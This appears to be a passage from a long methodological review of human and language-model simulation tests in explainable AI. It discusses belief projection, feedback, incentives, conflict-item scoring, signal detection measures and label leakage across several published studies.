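| Last 20 | Odd | 69 | 58 |

Gradients do better with both models when all the predictions count. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients seemed to need more training. But they chose the cut-off after seeing where accuracy rose, and a different cut-off could have produced a different ranking. Confirming the reversal would require more participants and a training period fixed in advance.

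The ranking also depended on the models in a second experiment, which involved no such exclusion. In it, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When choosing between the accurate model and the odd one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients, a difference that was not significant. When a weaker but ordinary model replaced the odd one, they were right 52% of the time with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing, and 85% with gradients.

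Participants also described how the worse model would fail. In the harder comparison, about half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% for gradients. Choosing the better model is a different task from predicting its output, so this result supports the general warning more than it supports the particular reversal.

### What feedback adds

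Everyone in the experiment with the odd model received feedback, so its effect can't be separated from that of the instruction. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and others made that comparison with a model that answers questions about pictures. They described it first in Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, and in a shorter version with some added conditions, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*

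The model, which the researchers called Vicki, picks one of 1,000 possible answers. Some of its answers follow odd but regular patterns. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it may give the main colour of the whole scene.

Each participant predicted Vicki's answers to a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", for 100 pictures. During the first 50, one group saw Vicki's answer and a running score after each prediction. The other group saw the same pictures but got no feedback. Neither group got feedback on the last 50, which were the test.

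People predicted 21% of Vicki's answers correctly without feedback and 51% with it. Part of this gain comes from learning what kind of answer to expect. Vicki outputs words such as "daytime" rather than a clock time when asked what time it is. But always giving Vicki's most common answer to each question would have scored only 31%, so people must also have learned how its answers varied from picture to picture.

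The comparison tests feedback better than the one with the odd model, but the groups were small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two participants per question in each condition, which would make 14 people per group, but their total of 28 people across two tasks would mean only seven per group.

It is also unclear whether feedback stopped people from giving their own answers. The researchers paired questions with random pictures, many of which made the question meaningless. A question about the colour of an umbrella, for example, has no correct answer if the picture contains no umbrella. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from items on which participants had no answer of their own.

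Comments from participants who had received feedback are mixed evidence on whether they predicted Vicki's answers. One thought Vicki was mistaken about some colours and wrote, "I tried my best to recreate her responses." Another complained of inaccuracy despite having "made sure to count", and so had apparently answered the question instead of predicting her answer.

In a separate task, people predicted only whether Vicki would be right or wrong. They couldn't give their own answer to the question, and every question suited its picture. Belief projection could still make them expect Vicki to be right too often.

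When 88 people did this task without training, they expected Vicki to be right on 75% of items, but it was right on only 62%. Of their predictions, 60% were correct. These figures imply that they identified about 79% of its successes but only about 30% of its failures. In the feedback comparison, which used fewer questions, accuracy was 63% without feedback and 76% with it. Someone who always expected Vicki to be right would have scored 58%. This comparison is stronger evidence that feedback can teach people something about a model's errors.

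Explanations gave no significant improvement over feedback alone on either task. The researchers tried heat maps and a display of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers. When they tested the materials on themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

High scores during training don't guarantee that people will do well afterwards. In one variant, participants saw groups of pictures for which Vicki had given the same answer and had to guess that answer. They were right 69% of the time during training, compared with 49% for people who saw single pictures. In the test, which used single pictures for everyone, they were right 42% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had trained on single pictures.

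Vicki may also have been easier to learn than the odd model because each participant saw the same question 100 times. In the reading-comprehension experiment, the question and the passage changed with every item, and participants had to notice that the model's answer was always a word from the end of the question.

How well people learn to predict a model also depends on the task. Colin and colleagues included a leaf-classification problem that is very hard for non-experts. People who had studied only pictures with the model's outputs correctly predicted 70% to 79% of new outputs, compared with 56% to 66% for the husky and wolf model. This fits the idea that people's own opinions interfere with learning, since most people are better at telling a husky from a wolf than at identifying a leaf. But the leaf model's rule may also have been easier to learn.

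In the hotel-review experiment, Arora and colleagues showed participants the model's output after every guess. Each participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts, including the edits they tried, yet their predictions stayed only a little better than chance. More feedback doesn't help much if people can't see what distinguishes one output from the other.

### Paying for matches

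González and colleagues suggest that their participants may have had too little incentive to look for patterns. They recommend pay schemes that encourage crowd workers to be more analytical and accurate. Paying for each prediction that matches the model's output could change behaviour, because it gives people a reason to make an effort and makes clear that a correct answer earns nothing if the model gave a different one.

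Arora and colleagues paid participants $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess of the model's output. With 30 reviews, a participant could earn at most $3 from guesses. They could also earn 20 cents each time their edit to a review changed the output. Participants in the experiments with Vicki received an average of $3, plus a score-based bonus that averaged 44 cents.

He and colleagues also paid participants for accurately predicting GPT-4o's choices, but the predictions still followed participants' own choices. Participants got no feedback as they went, so they had no chance to learn that GPT-4o chose differently.

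None of these studies included an otherwise identical group that was not paid for matches. The table lists each study's conditions and what we can learn from comparing them.

| Study | Model outputs shown | Pay for matches | What the comparisons can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | After each prediction | No | Effect of highlights, for two kinds of model |
| Colin and colleagues | During training | No | Effect of studying heat maps |
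| Baer and colleagues | After each training prediction | No | Effect of misplaced highlights |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | After each training prediction, for some groups | Yes | Effect of feedback with a running score |
| Arora and colleagues | After each prediction | Yes | Effect of explanations seen in training |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Link between predictions and own choices |

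*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) compares predictions with and without an incentive, but the predictors were language models playing for fictional money. They predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly, and were right 81.5% of the time with the incentive and 79.1% without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), and the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to real payments.

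Payment can't help participants who have no way of learning about the model, which may be why it had so little effect with the hotel reviews. It could matter more with the odd model, which always answered with the question's last word, because participants could have found that rule by comparing a few questions with the answers shown in the feedback. To test whether payment would make people look for the rule, a researcher could tell two groups that only matches with the model count, give both groups feedback, and pay only one for matches. Any difference between the groups would then come from the money and not from a clearer understanding of the task.

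## Scoring responses to tell imitation from opinion

Simulation accuracy counts a participant's answer as correct if it matches the model's output, whatever her reason for choosing it. If researchers also record her own answers, they can separately score the conflict items, where her opinion and the model's output differ.

### Scoring the conflict items

Two figures describe what a participant did on the conflict items:

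- the model share, which is the percentage of conflict items on which her prediction matches the model output;
- the own-answer share, which is the percentage on which her prediction matches her own answer.

When a person's own answer differs from the model's output and there are only two categories, her prediction must match one or the other, so the shares of predictions matching each add up to 100%. With more categories, a prediction can match neither, and the shares can add up to less.

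In an invented example, Ana and Ben each predict the film-review classifier's output on 40 reviews. Each disagrees with the classifier about 20 reviews and agrees about the other 20.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict items, prediction matches the model | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Conflict items, prediction matches own answer | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Other items, prediction matches both | 11 of 20 (55%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
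| Simulation accuracy | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

Their simulation accuracy is the same, but on the conflict items Ana mostly gives the classifier's answer and Ben mostly gives his own.

Ana doesn't necessarily know more about the classifier than Ben. When she went against her own answer, she matched the classifier's output on 14 of 23 reviews (61%), while Ben matched it on six of seven (86%). Someone who contradicted her own opinion on every item would have a model share of 100% without knowing anything about the model, so researchers need to report the results for the other items too.

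The shares are also imprecise when there are few conflict items. If a model is right on 85% of items, a careful reader will disagree with it on only about six of 40 items chosen at random. With six conflict items, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 points for 20 conflict items.

A participant can seem to imitate the model if she makes mistakes when recording her own answers. Suppose her opinion is always correct, she always predicts that the model will share it, and the model is right on 85 of 100 items. If she presses the wrong button on 4% of items when giving her own answers, about 3.4 of the 85 items on which she agrees with the model will look like conflict items, and her predictions will match the model on all of them. About 14.4 of the 15 real conflict items remain, so her model share is 3.4 out of 17.8, or 19%, when it should be zero.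 On a balanced test set, the same error rate gives a model share of only 4%.

### When to ask for own answers

If participants give their own answer just before each prediction, they may repeat it because it is fresh in their minds. Being asked both questions could instead remind them that the two answers can differ, making them less likely to repeat their own. Either way, the extra question may change their predictions.

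Asking participants for their own answer after the prediction does not affect the prediction, but it may change the answer they give. A participant who has just predicted "positive" may start to see the review more favourably. The risk is greater if she sees the model's output before answering, because she may adopt it as her own answer.

A pilot study in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed that people's own answers can move towards a model's output before they see it. For each apartment in a series, participants estimated the price, saw a model's prediction, and revised their estimate. Participants who could see how a simple model calculated its predictions made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions than other participants' were. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned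 the model's rule from earlier apartments and were using it to form their own estimates.

If participants in a simulation test adopted the model's rule as their own opinion, this would remove conflict items just as they were learning about the model. They would then look like people who assumed that the model agreed with them.

In their main experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected all the participants' own estimates before mentioning the model. Collecting people's own answers first, in a separate block, keeps the model and any explanations from influencing them. But participants then see every item twice and may repeat an answer they remember. The researchers checked for this by including a problem in the prediction stage that participants had not seen before.

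Asking a separate group for its opinions can't affect anyone's predictions, and it helps with choosing items. But it shows only what people usually think, so it doesn't suit scoring individuals. If 80% of the group call a review negative, a researcher who assumes every participant agrees will be wrong about roughly one in five.

A separate block at the start is probably best in most studies. The researcher can have some randomly chosen participants skip it, then check whether their predictions differ from the others'.

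### Predicting a model's price estimates

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants for both the model's answer and their own in two large experiments. The items were apartments in New York City, each described by eight features, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. For each apartment, participants:

1. guessed what price the model would predict;
2. saw the model's prediction;
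3. estimated what the apartment had actually sold for.

The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features or all eight, and participants either could or could not see its weight for each. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The researchers set up the eight-feature model to make the same predictions, after rounding, for all the ordinary apartments in the test. Participants first practised on ten apartments and saw the model's prediction and the actual price for each.

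The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 estimated prices without a model. The second had 750 participants, 152 of them without a model, and used prices divided by ten to be closer to typical American prices. The version published in 2021 gives the average distance between participants' guesses and the model's predictions on ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
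|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |

People predicted the simple model best when they could see its weights, but participants who saw all eight weights of the more complex model did worst in both experiments.

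To find out how well people would predict the model by giving their own price estimates, a researcher could compare the model's predictions with the estimates of the group without a model. The published version compares those estimates only with the actual prices, from which they differed by $331,000 on average in the first experiment. The model's average error on these apartments was about $180,000, so the group's estimates must have differed from its predictions by at least $150,000 on average (331 − 180 = 151). The participants who saw the two visible weights came closer than that, so they must have been using something they knew about the model. The other groups' errors were all above $150,000, so we can't tell from this limit whether they did better than people who ignored the model. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could work out the exact figure.

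With numerical answers, a prediction can fall anywhere between the participant's own answer and the model's output. If o is her own answer, m the model output and p her prediction, then

w = (p − o)/(m − o)

is 0 when she predicts her own answer and 1 when she predicts the model's output exactly. Suppose she thinks an apartment sold for $900,000, the model's prediction is $1.5 million, and she guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million. Then w = 300,000/600,000 = 0.5. The measure is undefined when she and the model agree, and unreliable when they nearly agree.

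Nobody can calculate w properly from the first two experiments, because participants gave their own estimates after seeing the model's prediction and may have moved towards it. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, collected estimates beforehand but didn't ask people to guess the model's predictions. It measured "weight of advice", which is how far people moved their own estimate towards the model's prediction after seeing it. The formula is similar to the one for w, but w measures how well people anticipated the model's prediction.

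The first two experiments also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment. Participants who couldn't see the model's weights guessed too low when predicting its valuation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that they wrongly assumed the model would take the odd layout into account. This looks like belief projection, since people expected the model to account for the same problems they saw. But without an earlier estimate from each participant, this reading is only plausible.

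### Asking whether the model will be right

A researcher can show participants the true label and ask whether the model will get the item right, instead of recording the participants' own answers. Everyone then knows the correct answer, so a participant who misreads a review can't predict a model error by accident.

This design shows whether people overestimate the model, but not whether they expect it to share their opinions. A participant who sees the label doesn't need to form her own opinion, and if she does form one, she may not believe the label. The question also draws participants' attention to the possibility of errors. With more than two categories, a participant can score well without knowing which wrong answer the model will give.

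The abstract of *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which people saw labelled images and predicted whether a classifier would label them correctly. But in the paper's account of the procedure, participants first said whether they thought a picture was about baseball, and then whether the classifier would label it that way. If that account is right, the researchers recorded both the participant's own answer and a prediction for every item.

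The 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures and received feedback after each one. In every block, half the pictures were about baseball, and the classifier classified 14 of the 20 correctly. One group saw single pictures throughout. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each picture's four "neighbours", the pictures most similar to it by the classifier's features. The table shows the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

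| Block | Single pictures | Neighbours shown from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The difference in the last block is highly significant, but 14.3 is barely better than the 14 that participants would have scored by always expecting the classifier to be right.

People who saw single pictures classified about 98% of them correctly. If they had predicted their own answer every time, they would have matched the classifier on about 13.8 pictures per block (14 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.02). They scored a point less than that in the last block, so they can't have been giving their own answers throughout. They must have predicted errors on some pictures, and those predictions must have been wrong more often than right. One participant wrote that only their confusion had changed during the experiment.

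The neighbours affected people's own answers as well as their predictions. That group classified 98.9% of pictures correctly in the first block, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that seeing the neighbours may have changed how people perceived the picture itself.

This makes the group's final score of 14.3 hard to interpret. Participants got 93.4% of their own answers right. By giving those answers, they would have matched the classifier on about 13.5 pictures if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, or about 15.3 if all their mistakes were on pictures that the classifier also got wrong. They may therefore have reached 14.3 partly by coming to agree with the classifier, without learning to predict it. Participants also did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the category that the classifier chose, so some may have just picked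 the majority category.

Scoring the conflict items would help separate these possibilities. Glasgow and colleagues call a prediction "discordant" if it differed from the participant's own answer. They report that people commented on 61% of discordant predictions and 58% of the others, but not how often the discordant predictions were right. Collecting participants' own answers before showing them the neighbours would also have revealed whose opinions changed.

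### Splitting the score when only true labels are available

If researchers have not recorded participants' own answers, they can still report the percentage of the model's correct outputs that participants predict (s₁ in the earlier formula) separately from the percentage of its errors that they predict (s₀). Here s₁ is the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used these two measures in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Three of them later wrote the theory described earlier, in which people start out expecting an AI to agree with them and then revise that expectation. In the 2021 experiment, 631 people each predicted how an image classifier had labelled 150 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

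The classifier had labelled 50 of the pictures correctly and 100 wrongly. For each picture it got wrong, participants chose between the true label and the classifier's label. For each one it got right, they chose between the true label and one that the classifier easily confused with it. They received no feedback. The instructions described the classifier as a robot that sometimes made mistakes, which understated its error rate of two-thirds.

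There were 15 conditions, which differed in three ways:

- The categories had either their real names or the names "Category A" and "Category B".
- Some participants saw two example pictures from each category. These were either a random selection or "helpful" ones, which the researchers chose because they led a simulated learner to the classifier's answer.
- Some participants saw saliency maps of the pictures.

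In one item, the classifier labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". The saliency map gave more weight to the weathervane on top of the barn than to the barn itself, which could alert a participant to the mistake.

The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the picture and the category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The table adds four imaginary participants: one chooses at random, one predicts the classifier perfectly, one always chooses the true label, and one always chooses the other label. Yang and colleagues use the first three for comparison and treat the third as a pure projector, someone who knows every right answer and assumes that the classifier does too.

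| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predicts perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always chooses the true label | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Always chooses the other label | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| No explanation (76 people) | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| Full explanation (66 people) | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

Without explanations, people's overall accuracy was the same as random guessing would give, but they clearly preferred the true label, choosing it on 85% of the items the classifier got right and 67% of those it got wrong. This preference was weaker than the pure projector's. With explanations, people predicted more of the classifier's errors and slightly fewer of its correct outputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that people project their beliefs onto the classifier, and that explanations reduce this and make people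 better at spotting its errors.

They acknowledge that the true label stands in for people's own answers, and justify this by citing people's high accuracy on ImageNet in other research. But the experiment included pairs as difficult as two breeds of terrier, on which many participants must have been unsure or mistaken. If someone mistakes a Yorkshire terrier for a silky terrier and the classifier does too, she will correctly predict the classifier's error by giving her own opinion. The 32.54% could therefore have arisen even if people gave their own opinion on every item and were sometimes wrong about the picture.

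### What familiarity adds

Yang and colleagues have better evidence that people's own knowledge affected their predictions. Seven raters said whether they could match pictures from each pair of categories to the right names. A pair's familiarity score is the proportion who said they could.

People who answer with their own opinions should choose the true label more often when they can easily recognise what is in the picture. They should therefore predict the classifier's correct outputs more accurately and its errors less accurately, and the results showed both effects. According to the researchers' statistical model, the odds of predicting a correct output would be about three times as high for a pair that all seven raters found familiar as for one that none did (e^1.10 ≈ 3.0), and the odds of predicting an error would be about 60% lower (e^−0.92 ≈ 0.40).

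This result is hard to explain unless participants were identifying the pictures themselves. But it doesn't show why they based their answers on what they saw. Someone who misread the task would choose the true label more often for familiar pictures, and so would someone who reasoned that a robot that "sometimes" makes mistakes is probably right about an easy picture.

Saliency maps weakened the link with familiarity. Yang and colleagues think the maps helped people see that the classifier might disagree with them, even about pictures they found easy. Across all the conditions, people who saw maps correctly predicted more of the classifier's errors but fewer of its correct outputs. Helpful examples improved predictions of correct outputs compared with random examples, but had no significant effect on predictions of errors.

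Participants could see the explanations during the test, and the researchers had chosen the helpful examples to point to the classifier's answer, so any improvement may not carry over to new pictures shown without explanations.

### Whether people spotted errors or just predicted more of them

A participant can predict more of a model's errors without getting any better at recognising them. If she becomes more suspicious of the model in general, she will predict errors more often, and some of those predictions will be right, but she will also lose points by predicting errors on items the model gets right.

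Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from her readiness to choose one of them. Applied to a simulation test, it works as follows:

1. Each item gives the participant some degree of suspicion that the model is wrong. Suspicion varies from item to item and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
2. On average, she is more suspicious of items the model gets wrong. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). If d′ is 0, she can't tell the model's errors from its correct outputs at all.
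3. She predicts an error whenever her suspicion is above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold makes her predict more errors of both kinds, real and imagined, but leaves d′ unchanged.

Let H, the hit rate, be the share of the model's errors that she predicts. Let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of its correct outputs on which she wrongly predicts an error. In the terms used above, H is specificity and F is one minus sensitivity. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

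d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive c means that she is reluctant to predict errors.

The next table applies these formulas to the group averages. The results are approximate and do not appear in the paper by Yang and colleagues.

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 32.54% | 43.98% |
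| False-alarm rate, F | 14.74% | 21.10% |
| z(H) | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| z(F) | −1.05 | −0.80 |
| d′ | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Threshold, c | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy if half the items were errors | 58.9% | 61.4% |

The groups hardly differ in their ability to recognise errors, but the full-explanation group has a much lower threshold for predicting one. If people without explanations had kept a d′ of 0.60 but lowered their threshold until their false-alarm rate matched the full-explanation group's 21.10%, they would have predicted about 42% of the errors. The lower threshold therefore accounts for roughly 9 of the 11 percentage points by which the full-explanation group did better on errors.

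A lower threshold raised simulation accuracy because two-thirds of the items were errors. As the earlier table shows, someone who predicted an error every time would have scored 67%, better than either group. On a balanced test set, the gain from explanations would be about 2.5 points instead of 5. If the classifier were right on 85% of items, reweighting the results as described earlier would put people without explanations ahead, 77% to 74%.

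Careless guessing can't explain the change. If people in the explanation group had guessed at random on enough items to reach a false-alarm rate of 21.10%, their hit rate would have risen to only about 36%, but it rose to 44%. They must have used some information about which outputs were wrong, from the explanations or the pictures.

Yang and colleagues could reply that a greater readiness to predict errors is what they mean by less belief projection. Someone who has stopped assuming that the classifier shares her opinion should have a lower threshold for predicting an error. This is a fair defence of the claim that explanations reduce projection, but not of the claim that people became much better at spotting errors, for which d′ would have to rise. People who saw no explanations might have changed in much the same way if they had been told that the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of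 the items. A control group given this information would show how much the explanations added.

### How far to trust d′

The difference in d′ between the two groups is about 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.14, judging from the published confidence intervals and treating the estimates as independent. The true difference could be zero or several times larger than this estimate. The calculation also uses group averages, which can hide differences between individuals. Yang and colleagues found that people varied more in how they responded when they had explanations, so some may have learned a good deal and others nothing. Calculating d′ for each participant would be better.

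When researchers have only true labels, d′ can also be well above zero for people who know nothing about the model. The group without explanations had a d′ of 0.60, although nobody in it had seen any of the classifier's outputs, probably because they found the same pictures difficult as the classifier did. The participant in the earlier example, who always gives her own answer, is right on 90% of the items the model gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong. She therefore has a hit rate of 40%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 1.03. Researchers should compare d′ between groups that saw the same items, and not treat a positive value as evidence of knowledge of the model.

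Recording participants' own answers avoids this problem. H is then the share of conflict items on which a participant's prediction differs from her own answer, and F is the same share for the other items. A participant who always gives her own answer scores zero on both, however often she makes the same mistakes as the model.

Ana's H is 70% and her F is 45%, so her d′ is 0.65. Ben's H is 30% and his F is 5%, so his d′ is 1.12. Although Ana matched the classifier more often on conflict items, Ben seems to have been better at judging when it would disagree with him. With only 20 items of each kind, however, the 0.47 difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

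If H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite and d′ can't be calculated directly. A common remedy is to add half a response to each count and one to each number of items, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21. A participant who never goes against her own answer then has a d′ close to zero, if she has similar numbers of conflict items and other items.

### Reading the patterns

The table lists patterns that a researcher may find. The last four rows apply when only true labels are available.

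| Pattern | What it suggests | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match own answers on nearly all conflict items | The participant isn't using any knowledge of where the model differs from her | Misreading the task, saving effort, belief projection, or a sensible best guess |
| Predictions match the model on most conflict items and most other items | She can tell when the model will disagree with her | Reading the output off an explanation that is in view |
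| Predictions match the model on most conflict items but on few others | She goes against her own opinion too readily | Some real knowledge, combined with too high an estimate of the model's error rate |
| Predictions often match neither the model nor her own answer (three or more categories) | She is trying to predict the model but has the wrong idea of how it works | Carelessness |
| High sensitivity and low specificity | Predictions follow the true label | Any of the four reasons for giving one's own answer |
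| Predictions follow the true label more closely on familiar items | People's own knowledge of the subject affects their predictions | A reasonable belief that the model does better on easy items |
| Specificity rises, sensitivity falls and d′ barely changes | People have become readier to predict errors | A small improvement in recognising errors |
| d′ is higher with explanations than without, on the same items | Explanations help people tell the model's errors from its correct outputs | Explanations that change people's own answers to match the model's |

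## When a language model takes the participant's place

Testing people is expensive, so studies such as Hase and Bansal's tend to be small. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as the simulator and ran more than 23,000 tests of 20 items each for about $7.

Language models cost little enough to run as simulators that researchers can compare many explanation methods and repeat each test with different items. But a simulator, like a person, can score well by giving its own answer, which here means the label it gives when it has no information about the classifier. *ConSim* acknowledges that language models do these classification tasks nearly as well as the classifiers they are supposed to predict.

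### How ConSim runs a test

*ConSim* compares methods that explain a classifier using concepts. Each method breaks the classifier's internal activity into components and estimates how much each one contributes to each category. The paper tries two ways of describing a component to the simulator, and the better one lists the five words that activate the component most. For a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession, one component has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and counts towards "dentist".

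A test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose 40 texts, 20 that the classifier labelled correctly and 20 that it labelled wrongly. They randomly assign 20 of the 40 to be learning examples and the rest to be test items.
2. The prompt describes the task and lists the categories. In some conditions it also lists the most important concepts for each category.
3. The simulator sees the learning examples with the classifier's outputs, and sometimes the concepts behind each output. Some conditions skip this step.
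4. The simulator labels the test items, without explanations of them.
5. The researchers calculate its simulation accuracy.

The split is random, so the test items usually include 8 to 12 errors, not exactly 10. Always giving the true label could therefore score 40% on one test and 60% on another, but it averages 50% over many tests.

The researchers ranked the methods by comparing their scores under identical conditions and counting how often each one won. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, and did so again in a smaller set of tests with two of Google's Gemini models as simulators.

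But when GPT-4o-mini had the real category names, its scores were no better with explanations than without them. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts.

The prompt gave the model good reason to label the texts itself. It began, "You are a classifier. For each sample, you have to predict the class." It called the classifier's outputs "labels" and didn't mention that another model had produced them. A person who labelled the texts as accurately as possible would have been following these instructions correctly.

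### What simulators score without information about the model

In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the procedure with six datasets and four simulators, all small by current standards, with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They added two kinds of explanation, LIME's word weights and short written reasons. For each setting, they drew 50 different selections of texts to make the averages more stable.

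Simulators that were given only the task description and the category names still scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

The choice of categories made such shared errors more likely. For the biographies, the researchers picked groups of three professions that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. A short biography of a surgeon can easily read like a physician's, whether a person or a model is classifying it.

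The IMDB film reviews gave a very different result. Without examples or explanations, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews. Because there are only two categories, a simulator that does this can match at most 20% of the classifier's errors, so its score cannot exceed 60%. Across all conditions, the simulators matched the classifier on 45% to 53% of reviews.

The simulators scored higher on the biography classifier than on the film-review classifier, even though they had no information about either. They did so because the biographies that were difficult for the classifier were also difficult for them. Their higher scores therefore don't show that the biography classifier was easier to understand.

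### How much examples and explanations added

Averaged over all datasets, three of the simulators scored about 64% to 68% in every condition. Concept explanations usually raised their scores by only one to three percentage points. The table compares scores with each kind of explanation to scores on the same prompt without it. The three concept prompts differed in whether they included learning examples and concepts for each example.

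| Simulator | Concepts | LIME | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher in all three prompts | Higher | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher in two of three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Higher in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower in two of three | Lower | Lower |

Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama's results may reflect its weaker ability. This is plausible, since Llama also matched the classifiers less often. But if a researcher drops a simulator after seeing that it gives the opposite result, the evidence will look more consistent than it is.

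The researchers propose that simulators mostly rely on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change their predictions only slightly. Several results support this:

- Any two prompts led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of items, even when one contained no information about the classifier.
- Explanations of very different quality could lead to the same score. One method described "dentist" mainly by its opposition to words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". On the set with dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods averaged 71.2%.
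- Explanations helped most with short texts labelled by emotion, where the simulator had to choose between categories as close as anger and annoyance. The simulators did worse on these texts without explanations, so they had more to gain.

The second result may have a simpler cause. A language model already associates teeth with biographies of dentists, and neither list of words shows when the classifier mistakes a dentist for a physician. The simulator would need that information to predict more of the classifier's errors.

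As Poché and colleagues acknowledge, none of this proves that the simulators ignored the explanations. A simulator can change many of its answers while its score barely changes. Suppose a simulator with no information about a two-way classifier matches it on 66 of 100 items. With explanations, it changes 16 of its answers, and its score rises to 68. Nine of those answers must have been wrong before the change, and the other seven must have been right.

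If the first set of answers counts as the simulator's own, the 34 items on which it didn't match the classifier are conflict items. With explanations, the simulator went against its own answer on nine of those 34 (26%) and on seven of the other 66 (11%). The formula in the previous section gives a d′ of about 0.6. This would suggest that the simulator had some ability to predict when the classifier's answer would differ from its own, although its score rose by only two points.

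Conflict items are easier to score with a simulator than with a person. If the researcher asks the two questions in separate conversations, the simulator has no memory of the first, so neither answer can affect the other. The researcher should also run the same prompt twice, because a simulator may change some answers even when the prompt stays the same, particularly on texts that are difficult for it.

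### Telling the simulator to simulate

Poché and colleagues also tested whether clearer instructions help. In one version of the prompt, they asked Qwen-3.5-9B to assign a class to each text and called the classifier's outputs "labels", much as in the original procedure. They began the other version with "You are simulating a text classifier", asked for the label that this classifier would assign, and added, "Your goal is to reproduce the classifier's output, even when you would otherwise disagree." In this version, they called the outputs in the learning examples the "model's prediction". The texts, examples and explanations were the same in both versions.

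The explicit instruction generally lowered the scores. The researchers present the size of the effect only in a chart, without stating the figures.

The simulator may have followed the instruction despite this result. The instruction may have led it to predict disagreements without helping it identify where they occur, and, as with people, predicting errors at random loses more matches than it adds. Comparing the two sets of predictions item by item would show whether the instruction made the simulator depart from its own answers more often.

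The experiment is unusual because it compares two prompts that are identical except that one includes an explicit instruction. But it tested only one language model and no people. People may respond differently, especially if they had assumed the task was ordinary labelling.

### Replacing the category names

*ConSim* also tried neutral category names, the remedy mentioned earlier. "Surgeon" becomes "Class_0", for example, and the simulator has to answer with that name. It may still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it can't give its own answer until it has worked out which name stands for surgeons, and without examples or explanations it can only guess.

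When the categories had neutral names, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's scores. This may have been due to label leakage, where an explanation reveals the meaning of a label that the researcher meant to hide. For example, an explanation that links "Class_0" with "surgery" and "surgical" reveals that the category is surgeons, and the simulator can then classify the biographies itself.

To test for leakage, Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that contained only leaked information. Its one concept for each category was the category's real name, so the simulator learned that "Class_0" corresponded to "surgeon". The explanation gave no information about how the classifier works or when it makes mistakes.

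With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator and neutral category names, the made-up explanation beat every real method. Its average score was 13.8 percentage points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best real method, a sparse autoencoder (a small neural network that finds components in the classifier's activity). When the real category names were visible, the made-up explanation raised scores by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

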